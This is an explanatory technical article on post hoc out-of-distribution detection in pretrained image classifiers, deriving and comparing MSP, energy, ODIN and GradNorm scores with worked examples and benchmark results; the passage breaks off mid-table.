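# Gradient norms and activation clipping for out-of-distribution detection in pretrained classifiers

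## What does it mean to detect unfamiliar inputs with a classifier that is already trained?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a classifier learned in training. An image classifier gives every image a label from a fixed list, so a network that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and trucks will give one of those labels even to a photograph of a house number. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the difficulty to the closed-set assumption that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. In practice, models receive many other kinds of input. Anomaly detection, novelty detection and open-set recognition address closely related problems, mostly with little contact between the fields. Open-set recognition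 is the closest, since it also requires a multi-class classifier to label familiar inputs and reject the rest.

A post hoc method detects unfamiliar inputs using a classifier that is already trained. It leaves the weights unchanged and computes a score from the values the network produces for each input, so it suits anyone who has downloaded a pretrained network and cannot or will not retrain it. The alternative is to train the classifier differently from the start. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods and found that special training did better on small image sets, while post hoc methods gave the best results on ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Huang, Geng and Li (2021) proposed the post hoc method GradNorm in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, and Sun, Guo and Li (2021)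 proposed another, ReAct, in *ReAct*.

### From an image to a confident label

Let x be the photograph of the house number. The layers before the final one turn x into a vector h of m numbers, called the penultimate features. Each number in h is an activation. In most of the networks considered here, a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, comes just before h, so activations are zero or positive. In ResNet-50, the convolutional network usually used as the test case, m is 2,048.

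The final layer is linear. It has a weight matrix W, with one row per class and one column per feature, and a vector b with one bias per class. From these it computes the logits,

f = Wh + b,

one raw score for each of the K classes. (Some papers write the transpose of W, and nothing depends on it.) The label is the class with the largest logit. To get probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by the total:

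pₖ = exp(fₖ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Suppose the cat, dog and truck network has only two features, zero biases, and weight rows (2, 1) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 1) for truck. If the house number yields h = (3, 2), the cat logit is 2·3 + 1·2 = 8, the dog logit is 2 and the truck logit is −1. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.997, 0.002 and 0.0001, so the network classifies the house number as a cat.

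The softmax divides a total probability of one among the known labels, leaving none for "none of these". It also exaggerates differences between logits, because the exponential grows quickly. If the cat logit is 6 higher than the next, cat gets exp(6), or about 400, times the probability of the next label. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, use this fast growth to explain why softmax outputs on unfamiliar inputs are rarely uniform. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the top class's probability averaged 91%.

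Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the stronger result that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's top probability tends to 1 as almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant. Past some point, the scaled input stays in one region. The logits then change at constant rates, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others keeps widening. Pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, and the measured effect there is milder. When Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, its average top probability was 0.95 on CIFAR-10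 test images and 0.80 on house numbers from a set called SVHN.

### Turning the outputs into a score

A detection score S(x) assigns each input x a number, by convention higher for inputs that look in-distribution. The detector accepts x if S(x) is at least some threshold γ and flags it as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. Researchers usually set γ so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which requires no OOD examples.

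The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the largest pₖ. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. They warned that the probability is misleading when taken at face value, but it can still rank inputs well. For the digit classifier that gave noise an average of 91%, a real digit scored higher than a noise image 90% of the time.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed to work with the logits before the softmax normalises them. Their energy score, at its usual setting, is

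S(x) = log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The name comes from physics, where the energy is the negative of this quantity, so familiar inputs have low energy and a high score. The sign is easy to get wrong. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, gives the correct formula for the energy but then says that OOD inputs have lower energy, when they tend to have higher energy.

For an ordinary photograph of a cat, the toy network has h = (3, 6) and logits of 12, 6 and 3, each 4 higher than for the house number. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax, so the MSP is 0.997 for both images and no threshold on it can separate them. The energy score is 12.0 for the cat and 8.0 for the house number, so a threshold of 10 separates them. Liu and colleagues show a similar pair of real images, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a house number, with MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99 but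 energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

The energy score equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the MSP. For a confident prediction that logarithm is close to zero, so the energy score is roughly the largest logit. MSP discards the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, and hence to raise their scores. But the standard training loss depends only on the differences between logits and does not fix their overall level, so measurements are needed to determine whether that level helps distinguish unfamiliar inputs.

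### Counting errors: FPR95 and AUROC

Take ten in-distribution and ten OOD inputs with these scores:

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 20, 19, 18, 17, 15, 14, 13, 11, 9, 6 |
| OOD | 16, 12, 10, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs through, so lower is better. Here, 95% of the ten in-distribution inputs is 9.5, so all ten have to pass and the threshold must be 6. Five of the ten OOD inputs (16, 12, 10, 8 and 7) also reach 6, so FPR95 is 50%.

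AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. The ten inputs of each kind here form 100 such pairs. The four highest in-distribution scores are each higher than all ten OOD scores, which accounts for 40 pairs. The 15, the 14 and the 13 are each higher than nine OOD scores, the 11 is higher than eight, the 9 is higher than seven and the 6 is higher than five. The in-distribution input therefore scores higher in 87 of the 100 pairs, so AUROC is 87%, compared with 50% for chance.

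FPR95 depends on the few in-distribution inputs that score lowest, so it can change much more than AUROC. If the lowest in-distribution score were 8.5 instead of 6, FPR95 would drop from 50% to 30%, while AUROC would rise only from 87% to 89%.

FPR at 95% is not always comparable between papers, because they differ in which class they treat as positive. Liu, Huang, Sun and their colleagues treat in-distribution inputs as positive, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR at 95% is the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the toy scores, the detector has to flag everything up to 16 to catch all ten OOD inputs. This includes six familiar inputs, so the FPR is 60% instead of 50%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

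### The two usual test suites

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, built the first of the two suites because earlier tests used small images and few classes. They found that MSP performed much worse with more classes, with its average FPR95 rising from 17.34% for networks trained on 50 ImageNet classes to 76.94% for those trained on all 1,000. Their suite uses ImageNet-1k as the in-distribution set and draws OOD images from four other collections. For three of these, they hand-picked classes that ImageNet-1k lacks. The selection was imperfect, and Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, later removed images of known classes from test sets of this kind.

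Zhang and colleagues' suite, OpenOOD v1.5, keeps two of the four collections and adds harder ones.

| OOD test set | Contents | Huang and Li | OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | plants; 10,000 images from 110 classes | yes | far-OOD |
| SUN | natural scenes; 10,000 images from 50 classes | yes | no |
| Places | scenes; 10,000 images from 50 classes | yes | no |
| Textures | surface patterns; 5,640 images | yes | far-OOD |
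| OpenImage-O | varied photographs from the Open Images collection | no | far-OOD |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images from 980 classes of the larger ImageNet-21K | no | near-OOD |
| NINCO | 5,879 images | no | near-OOD |

Bitterwolf and colleagues made NINCO, a dataset that covers 64 classes. They inspected every image to make sure that it contains no ImageNet-1k object, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

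Near-OOD inputs are meant to be close in content to the training classes, and far-OOD inputs distant from them. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD sets differed from the training data only in what the images showed, whereas far-OOD sets also differed plainly in style. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 varied classes, which makes it hard to decide which new classes are close, so Zhang and colleagues sorted its OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and put the sets on which detectors did worse in the near-OOD group. The suite also reserves 5,000 ImageNet images and some of OpenImage-O for tuning, so that researchers don't have to choose a method's settings on the test images.

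Neither baseline does well on these suites. Sun and colleagues measured MSP and energy with a ResNet-50 on Huang and Li's four sets and found an average FPR95 of 66.95% for MSP and 58.41% for energy, so even energy accepts more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar. In OpenOOD v1.5, energy improves on MSP only on the far-OOD sets, where its AUROC is 89.47% against 85.23% for MSP. On the near-OOD sets the two are about level, at 75.89% for energy and 76.02% for MSP. The height of the logits therefore carries some information, but apparently not the kind that distinguishes a known class from a similar new one.

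### New classes and altered pictures of old ones

All of these test sets contain new classes. Researchers call the appearance of new classes semantic shift, and a change in how known classes look covariate shift. A blurred photograph of a dog, for example, is still in-distribution for a classifier with a dog class, and the right answer is still "dog". The detectors discussed here are meant to detect only semantic shift.

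Detectors often flag altered pictures of familiar things as well as pictures of unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet-1k tests after adding more images of known classes to the in-distribution side: corrupted images, drawings and other restyled versions, and newly collected photographs. Most methods lost more than ten points of AUROC on the near-OOD sets, and MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%.

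Flagging altered images could be defended on the grounds that ResNet-50 labels only 54% of the enlarged in-distribution set correctly, against 76% of the ordinary test images. Zhang and colleagues reply that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurred dog unknown, and that a system which refuses to label flagged inputs also discards the altered images it would have labelled correctly. Their reply seems right for the task as defined. Warning users of likely mistakes of any kind is a different task, which neither test suite measures in its standard form.

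### Where GradNorm and ReAct act

Both methods work at the last step of the network, where W turns h into logits. *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes methods that only compute a score from methods that alter the network's calculation before scoring. GradNorm only computes a score, so it leaves the features, logits and label unchanged. It runs the image through the network as usual, takes the gradient of a loss with respect to W, and uses the size of that gradient as S(x).

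ReAct changes how the logits are calculated. It reduces every activation in h above a limit c to c, multiplies the clipped vector by W and adds b, then applies an ordinary score, energy by default, to the new logits. Clipping can also change the predicted label, since the label comes from the logits. Sun and colleagues note that once an input has been accepted as in-distribution, its label can be computed from the original h.

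## How does the size of a gradient become a sign of novelty?

A gradient measures how fast one number changes as each of several others increases slightly. In training, the first number is the loss, and the others are the network's weights. The loss measures how far the network's probabilities are from a target, normally the correct label. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

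After training, we can compute the same gradient for a single new image without changing the weights. A new image comes without a correct label, so the loss needs another target. Researchers have tried the predicted label, a label that marks every class as present, and a uniform distribution over the classes. This choice can determine whether familiar or unfamiliar images have larger gradients.

### Gradients in earlier detectors

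Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used a gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. Their method, ODIN, starts from MSP and changes it in two ways. It divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before the softmax, which makes the probabilities much more even. It also shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the top class's probability:

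x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)).

Here S(x; T) is the top probability at temperature T, and the detection score is the top probability for the shifted image x̃.

For a small ε, the shift raises the logarithm of the score by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries), so images with larger gradients gain more. On a DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradients than most OOD images, so the shift widened the gap between their scores. ODIN benefits from this difference in gradient size but never uses the size itself as a score.

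ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% for MSP to 4.3% when the OOD images were patches cropped from TinyImageNet. For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues chose T and ε on 1,000 images held out from that same set, though they report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little. ODIN helped much less when the new classes resembled the old ones. When they trained the DenseNet on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and used the other 20 as OOD, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%.

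Other papers took the gradient with respect to the weights. *Classification Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks Based on Gradient Information* (Oberdiek, Rottmann and Gottschalk, 2018) used the predicted label as the target. A large gradient then means that the network would have to change a lot if its prediction were correct, which the paper calls "re-learning-stress" and treats as a sign of uncertainty. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the L1 norm of the gradient separated correctly classified digits from letters with an AUROC of 87.2%, slightly below the 87.6% for MSP. *GraN* (2020) applied the same target to a different problem, detecting misclassified images and images altered to fool the network, with a separate L1 norm for each layer.

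In *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2020), Lee and AlRegib chose a target that never occurs in training, a "confounding label" that marks every class as present at once. They reasoned that a network already has the features it needs for a familiar image and would only have to link them to this label. For an unfamiliar image, it would also have to learn new features, so the gradient should be larger. In a first test on a network trained on handwritten digits, the digits produced smaller gradients than photographs and house numbers.

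For each image, they computed the squared L2 norm (the sum of the squared entries) of the gradient for each group of weights or biases in the network. They then trained a second, two-layer classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones using the list of norms for each image, rather than using the gradient's size directly as a score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, AUROC was 99.84%, compared with 88.30% for MSP. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) later used the same kind of label and the same squared norms.

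This second classifier was trained on 40% of the images from each set, including examples of the kind of unfamiliar image it was meant to detect. In most uses nobody has such examples. The method also detected blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted CIFAR-10 images with AUROCs of at least 99.75%, which is a fault if the detector is supposed to flag only new classes.

### GradNorm step by step

GradNorm needs no second classifier and no OOD examples. Let C be the number of classes (K in the earlier formulas). For each image, the method has four steps:

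1. Run the image through the network as usual to get the penultimate features h and the class probabilities p.
2. Take as the target the uniform distribution u, which gives every class a probability of 1/C, and compute how far p is from it.
3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to W, the weights of the final layer.
4. Add up the absolute values of all the entries in the gradient. The sum is the detection score, and a higher score means that the image is more likely to be in-distribution.

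The distance in step 2 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D = Σⱼ (1/C) · log((1/C) / pⱼ).

The KL divergence between the uniform distribution and the classifier's softmax output p is zero when p is uniform and grows as p concentrates on a few classes. It differs from the cross-entropy loss with a uniform target only by a constant, so the two have the same gradient. That gradient is the average of C gradients, each computed by treating one of the C classes as the correct label, so GradNorm takes every label into account without having to pick one.

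### Deriving the score

The gradient at the final layer has a simple form. At temperature T, the softmax gives log pⱼ = fⱼ/T − log Σₖ exp(fₖ/T). Putting this into the divergence gives

D = log Σₖ exp(fₖ/T) − (1/CT) Σⱼ fⱼ − log C.

At the usual setting of T = 1, the first term is the energy score, so D is the energy score minus the average logit and a constant.

Next, consider how D changes with a single logit fⱼ. The derivative of the first term is pⱼ/T and that of the second is −1/(CT), so

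∂D/∂fⱼ = (pⱼ − 1/C)/T = −(1 − C·pⱼ)/(CT).

This is the gap between the probability of class j and an equal share, divided by T.

The weight Wⱼᵢ connects feature i to class j. It affects only the logit fⱼ, and fⱼ changes by hᵢ for each unit of change in the weight. The chain rule multiplies the two rates:

∂D/∂Wⱼᵢ = −hᵢ · (1 − C·pⱼ)/(CT).

So the gradient is a table with one row per class and one column per feature, and each entry is a number that depends only on the feature times a number that depends only on the class. The sum of the absolute values then splits into two factors:

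S = UV/(CT), where U = Σᵢ|hᵢ| and V = Σⱼ|1 − C·pⱼ|.

U is the total size of the features, and V measures how far the probabilities p are from uniform. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that V is proportional to the total variation distance between p and the uniform distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same group of classes.

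### A worked example

Take a network with three classes and two features, and set T = 1. An image has h = (3, 1), so U = 4, and probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The gaps between these and one third are 0.567, −0.283 and −0.283. Multiplying each gap by each feature gives the gradient:

| | Feature 1 (h = 3) | Feature 2 (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 1.70 | 0.57 |
| Class 2 | −0.85 | −0.28 |
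| Class 3 | −0.85 | −0.28 |

The absolute values add up to 4.53. The formula gives the same answer with less work: V = 1.7 + 0.85 + 0.85 = 3.4, and 4 × 3.4 / 3 = 4.53. Two more images show what each factor contributes:

| Image | U | Probabilities | V | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large features, confident prediction | 4 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.4 | 4.53 |
| Small features, confident prediction | 2.5 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.4 | 2.83 |
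| Small features, unsure prediction | 2.5 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

Smaller features cut the score from 4.53 to 2.83. A less confident prediction then cuts it to 0.83.

V reaches its maximum of 2(C − 1) when one class has all the probability. With three classes, the maximum is 4, and raising the top probability from 0.99 to 0.999 increases V only from 3.94 to 3.99. V is therefore practically constant among images that the network classifies with near certainty, so only U can be used to distinguish them.

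The cat and the house number from the earlier toy network are such a case. Both had a top probability of 0.997, so both have a V of 3.98. But the cat's features, 3 and 6, add up to 9, and the house number's, 3 and 2, add up to 5. GradNorm gives the cat 12.0 and the house number 6.6.

In the toy network, the familiar image has larger features because the example was built that way. The formula does not guarantee this for real images, and an unfamiliar image with large features and a confident prediction will be misclassified as familiar. Huang and colleagues measured U and V for a network trained on ImageNet-1k and found that each tends to be larger for in-distribution images, with considerable overlap.

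### How the target reverses the direction

Oberdiek and colleagues treated a large gradient as a sign of uncertainty, while GradNorm treats it as a sign that the input is familiar. Both can be right because they compute the loss against different targets.

With the predicted label as the target, the loss is small when the network is confident. The gap for the predicted class is its probability minus 1, and the gap for every other class is just that class's probability. The absolute gaps add up to 2(1 − p_max), where p_max is the top probability, so at T = 1 the L1 norm of the final-layer gradient is

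2U(1 − p_max).

When the target is the predicted label, the gradient goes to zero as the prediction becomes certain. With a uniform target, the gradient is large for a certain prediction because that prediction is as far from the target as it can be. The first and last images in the table above scored 4.53 and 0.83 with the uniform target. With the predicted label as the target, their gradient norms are 0.8 and 2.5, so the order is reversed.

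Huang and colleagues observed this reversal on real images. With the predicted label as the target, in-distribution images had smaller gradients than out-of-distribution images, but the two groups overlapped heavily. Even after the researchers flipped the score's sign so that a higher score again meant a more familiar image, the predicted label did much worse than the uniform target, with an FPR95 48.35 points higher on the SUN scenes. They conclude that a detector should use information about all the labels.

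The formulas suggest a more specific reason. Familiar images tend to have larger features and more confident predictions. With a uniform target, both raise the gradient norm. With the predicted label as the target, large features still raise the norm but confidence lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel. In the table, two images with the same confident prediction have norms of 0.8 (U = 4) and 0.5 (U = 2.5), so the one with larger features looks less familiar.

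Lee and AlRegib found smaller gradients for familiar images, but this does not directly contradict GradNorm's finding, because the methods differ. Lee and AlRegib's loss is a binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, with "yes" as the target for all of them. Its gradient depends on how high each logit is by itself, whereas the softmax in GradNorm's loss depends only on the differences between logits. Lee and AlRegib also used every layer. Igoe and colleagues, however, describe both losses as the same divergence from the uniform distribution, and see two conflicting intuitions behind one method.

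Some papers use the name GradNorm for a different score. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the gradient with respect to the input image. The target is the predicted label, and larger values mean OOD. The paper credits this definition to Huang and colleagues, whose score uses different variables, a different target and norm, and the opposite sign. *DAVIS* (2026) gives the original definition. Comparing published figures for GradNorm therefore requires checking which score each paper used.

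The input-gradient version also seems to conflict with ODIN, where Liang and colleagues found larger input gradients for familiar images. Temperature probably explains most of the difference. At T = 1, a confident prediction has almost no gradient toward its own label, so familiar images tend to have small gradients. At T = 1,000, the probabilities are nearly even for every image, so confidence no longer shrinks the gradient.

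### The results from 2021

Huang and colleagues ran their main test on the four OOD sets of the ImageNet suite, with a ResNetv2-101 that Google had trained on ImageNet-1k. They compared GradNorm with MSP, ODIN, energy and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from the average features of the nearest class. The table gives FPR95 in percent for each set, and the averages.

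| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 63.69 | 79.98 | 81.44 | 82.73 | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| ODIN | 62.69 | 71.67 | 76.27 | 81.31 | 72.99 | 82.56 |
| Energy | 64.91 | 65.33 | 73.02 | 80.87 | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 96.34 | 88.43 | 89.75 | 52.23 | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| GradNorm | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 | 86.31 |

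GradNorm's average FPR95 was 16.33 points lower than that of energy, the next-best method. It did best on every test set except Textures, where Mahalanobis did better. It was still a weak detector, since it accepted more than half of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

Huang and colleagues ran ODIN without its gradient step in this comparison. They had found that shifting the pixels did not help on ImageNet, so they set ε to zero and kept only the temperature of 1,000. The table therefore compares GradNorm with a temperature-scaled MSP and provides little evidence about input gradients.

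They also reproduced the method of Lee and AlRegib on the same network, using random noise instead of real OOD images to train the second classifier. Its average FPR95 was 70.15%, about the same as energy's, but on Textures it was 43.39%, well below GradNorm's 61.42%.

GradNorm had the best averages on the other networks as well:

| Network and training set | Lowest FPR95 among the others | GradNorm FPR95 | Highest AUROC among the others | GradNorm AUROC |
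|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet-1k | 51.29 (energy) | 41.00 | 87.30 (energy) | 88.07 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 37.16 (Mahalanobis) | 28.39 | 92.59 (energy) | 93.12 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 70.57 (energy) | 56.10 | 78.01 (energy) | 81.72 |

GradNorm's lead is much smaller in AUROC than in FPR95. On the DenseNet, its AUROC lead is less than one point. GradNorm seems to help most with the lowest-scoring familiar images, which determine the FPR95 threshold, and less with the overall ranking.

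The CIFAR averages also include some poor results. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, GradNorm wrongly accepted only 1.12% of the images cropped from LSUN, a collection of scenes, while energy accepted 21.90%. But on Places365, another collection of scenes, GradNorm accepted 88.74% and energy 82.55%, and GradNorm's AUROC was seven points lower. GradNorm also did worse than ODIN and energy on Places365 when the training set was CIFAR-10. These first results come from the group that proposed the method, and later benchmarks have tested it on other networks and harder OOD sets.

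### Which choices matter

GradNorm involves several choices, including which weights to use, how to measure the size of the gradient and what temperature to set. Huang and colleagues varied each in turn on the ImageNet suite, using the same four OOD sets as in their main results. The best settings may therefore look a little better here than they would on new data.

The choice of layer made a large difference. The ResNetv2-101 has four blocks of layers before the final layer. Gradients from the first three blocks gave an average FPR95 between 71.73% and 74.34%, and those from the fourth gave 65.07%. The final layer alone did best, at 54.70%. Using all the weights together gave 69.35%, which was worse than using only the final layer. The L1 norm over the whole network is the sum of the norms for each layer, so the less useful early layers can outweigh the final one.

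Huang and colleagues conclude from this that the last layer will always be the best choice, but their experiment covers only one network and one kind of score. *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size. It averages the gradients of the training images in each class and measures how much of a new image's gradient lies in the space that these averages span. The best set of weights for this score differed from one model to another.

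**Norm.** An Lq norm raises the absolute value of each entry to the power q, adds up the results and takes the q-th root. The larger q is, the more the largest entries count, and L∞ is simply the largest entry. For the final layer, any such norm splits into a factor for the features and a factor for the probabilities, just as L1 does. These are the FPR95 figures for a selection of norms:

| Norm | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
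|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0.5 | 65.28 | 51.98 | 67.39 | 41.54 | 56.55 |
| L0.8 | 66.25 | 54.52 | 69.01 | 33.40 | 55.80 |
| L1 | 50.03 | 46.48 | 60.86 | 61.42 | 54.70 |
| L2 | 65.88 | 76.09 | 80.14 | 85.20 | 76.83 |
| L∞ | 76.42 | 84.41 | 85.01 | 88.40 | 83.56 |

Norms above L1 do much worse than L1 on all four sets. Compared with L1, L0.8 almost halves the error on Textures but does worse on the other three sets, and its average is only 1.1 points behind. The sudden change between L0.8 and L1 is odd, because the score changes smoothly with q, and it is a reason to treat L1's narrow lead with caution.

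Huang and colleagues suggest that the L1 norm works best because it captures information equally from all dimensions of the gradient. *GradOrth* (2023) gives almost the same explanation for why the L2 norm works best in its later method, which projects gradients. Since the explanation is used to support both norms, it does not explain either result very well. The best norm probably depends on what the rest of the method does with the gradient.

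A temperature of T = 1 gave the lowest average FPR95, 54.70%, compared with 55.19% at T = 2. T = 2 was better on the two scene collections, and lowered FPR95 on SUN from 46.48% to 41.03%. The average rose to about 71% at temperatures far from 1 in either direction.

The formula explains the results at low T. As T approaches zero, the softmax gives nearly all the probability to the top class for every image. V is then the same for every image, so the score ranks images by U alone. At T = 0.0625, the average FPR95 was 70.95%, almost the same as the 71.00% for U alone.

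At a high temperature, V is roughly proportional to the total distance of the logits from their average, so it measures how spread out all 1,000 logits are rather than how confident the prediction is. This quantity evidently separates the images less well. Huang and colleagues instead attribute the poorer separation to the probabilities becoming nearly uniform, which shrinks V toward zero. But a detector depends only on how images rank, and shrinking every score by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged.

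Used alone, the factor U gave an average FPR95 of 71.00% and V gave 73.18%. Their product gave 54.70%, more than 16 points lower than either. The two factors fail on different images: V was better on iNaturalist (66.14% against 77.84%), and U was better on SUN (61.90% against 69.49%). The product also did clearly better than the KL divergence itself, which depends only on the logits and has no separate factor for the size of the features.

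GradNorm did worse on wider networks when Huang and colleagues compared five models from the same Google family. Tripling the width raised average FPR95 from 55.84% to 66.20% for the 101-layer network and from 56.91% to 61.74% for the 50-layer network. Going from 50 to 101 layers at the original width made little difference. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images more alike. They give no figures for MSP or energy on these models, so the decline may not be specific to GradNorm.

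The arrangement of the features may also matter. After long training, the features of images from one class often cluster tightly around their average, an effect called neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that gradient-based scores are more competitive with other scores where this clustering is weaker. They did not test the models in the width comparison, so it is only a guess that neural collapse affected those results.

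### What it costs to run

GradNorm adds very little computation to classifying an image because it uses only the final layer's gradient and doesn't need to work back through the rest of the network. Huang and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. The formula reduces it further. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, as in a ResNet-50, the gradient has about two million entries, but S requires only the sum of the 2,048 activations and the sum of 1,000 gaps. *Pixel-wise Gradient Uncertainty for Convolutional Neural Networks applied to Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2023) applies a similar shortcut to networks that label every pixel, where a separate backward pass for each pixel would be very slow. Because the score can be computed without any gradient, there is also a dispute over whether gradients contribute anything to it.

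ODIN takes more computation because it has to carry the gradient back to the pixels and then run the shifted image through the network again. ODIN took more than three times as long as MSP in timings for *Gradient Short-Circuit* (2025) when processing a few images at a time. The Mahalanobis method takes less computation than ODIN for each new image, but it first has to collect features from the whole training set, which is slow for ImageNet.

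With T = 1 and the L1 norm fixed, the threshold is the only setting to tune in GradNorm. GradNorm does not change the predicted labels, so it does not reduce clean accuracy, the share of familiar images that the classifier labels correctly.

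## Does the gradient add anything that the features and outputs do not already contain?

GradNorm's score equals the size of the features times a measure of how far the prediction is from uniform. A forward pass already gives both numbers, and Igoe and colleagues concluded that GradNorm works because it combines them, not because it uses gradients. If they are right, researchers looking for a better detector should try other combinations of features and outputs. Gradients for the rest of the network may be worth computing if gradients contain information that the features and outputs lack.

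### Two opposite predictions

Lee and AlRegib expected larger gradients for unfamiliar images, because the network would have to learn new features for them. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis.

Huang and colleagues expected gradients to be larger for familiar images, because confident predictions are far from the uniform target. They assume only that the network is less confident about unfamiliar images, and they make no claim about learning new features.

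Some papers still assume that OOD inputs produce larger gradients and others that familiar inputs do, and papers sometimes confuse the two ideas. *Gradient Short-Circuit* cites a finding that gradients are larger and more erratic for OOD inputs, and in the same paragraph cites GradNorm as support, although GradNorm relies on familiar inputs having larger gradients. The appendix to *GradOrth* incorrectly describes GradNorm as treating high norms as a sign of OOD inputs.

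### What the last layer's gradient contains

The chain-rule step used to derive GradNorm works for any loss that depends on the network only through its logits. If g is the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to the logits, then

∂L/∂Wⱼᵢ = gⱼ · hᵢ.

For cross-entropy at T = 1, gⱼ is the probability of class j minus its target. A different loss or target changes g, but the gradient is still the outer product of g and h.

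Every score computed from this gradient, whether it uses the size or the direction, is therefore a function of the features, the logits and the chosen target. No backward pass is necessary. For GradNorm the function is

S = (2/T) · ‖h‖₁ · TV(p, u),

where ‖h‖₁ is the feature factor U from before and TV(p, u) = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − 1/C| is the total variation distance.

Huang and colleagues also derived this product and presented it as a strength, because the gradient combines information from the features and the outputs. Igoe and colleagues took it to mean that the gradient is unnecessary. Experiments can test whether the gradient combines the two unusually well, so that simply multiplying a feature score by an output score is unlikely to do better.

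### A second gradient score

To see whether GradNorm's particular loss matters, Igoe and colleagues designed another gradient score, ExGrad. GradNorm averages the gradients for all the labels and then takes the norm. ExGrad takes the norm for each label first, then averages the norms, weighting each label by the probability that the network gives it:

S = Σₖ pₖ · ‖∇ log pₖ‖₁.

At the last layer, with T = 1, the gradient for label k has an L1 norm of 2‖h‖₁(1 − pₖ), so

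S = 2‖h‖₁ · Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ).

The sum is zero for a certain prediction and largest for a uniform one, so a high ExGrad score should mean an unfamiliar image.

The two factors can work against each other, as they do when the predicted label is the target. Among the three example images used earlier for GradNorm, the one with the uncertain prediction correctly gets the highest ExGrad score, 3.10. But of the two images with the same confident prediction, the one with larger features scores 1.48 and the one with smaller features scores 0.93, so larger features make the image look less familiar.

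### Small image sets

Igoe and colleagues first used three small image sets: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and CIFAR-10. They took a pretrained network for each set and tested it against the other two, which gave six pairings, with 10,000 test images from each set. They compared seven gradient scores with two scores that use only the predicted probabilities. One of these was the total variation distance, which is GradNorm without the feature norm. These are the AUROCs in percent, with last-layer gradients for GradNorm and ExGrad:

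| Training set | OOD set | Total variation alone | GradNorm | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 96.3 |
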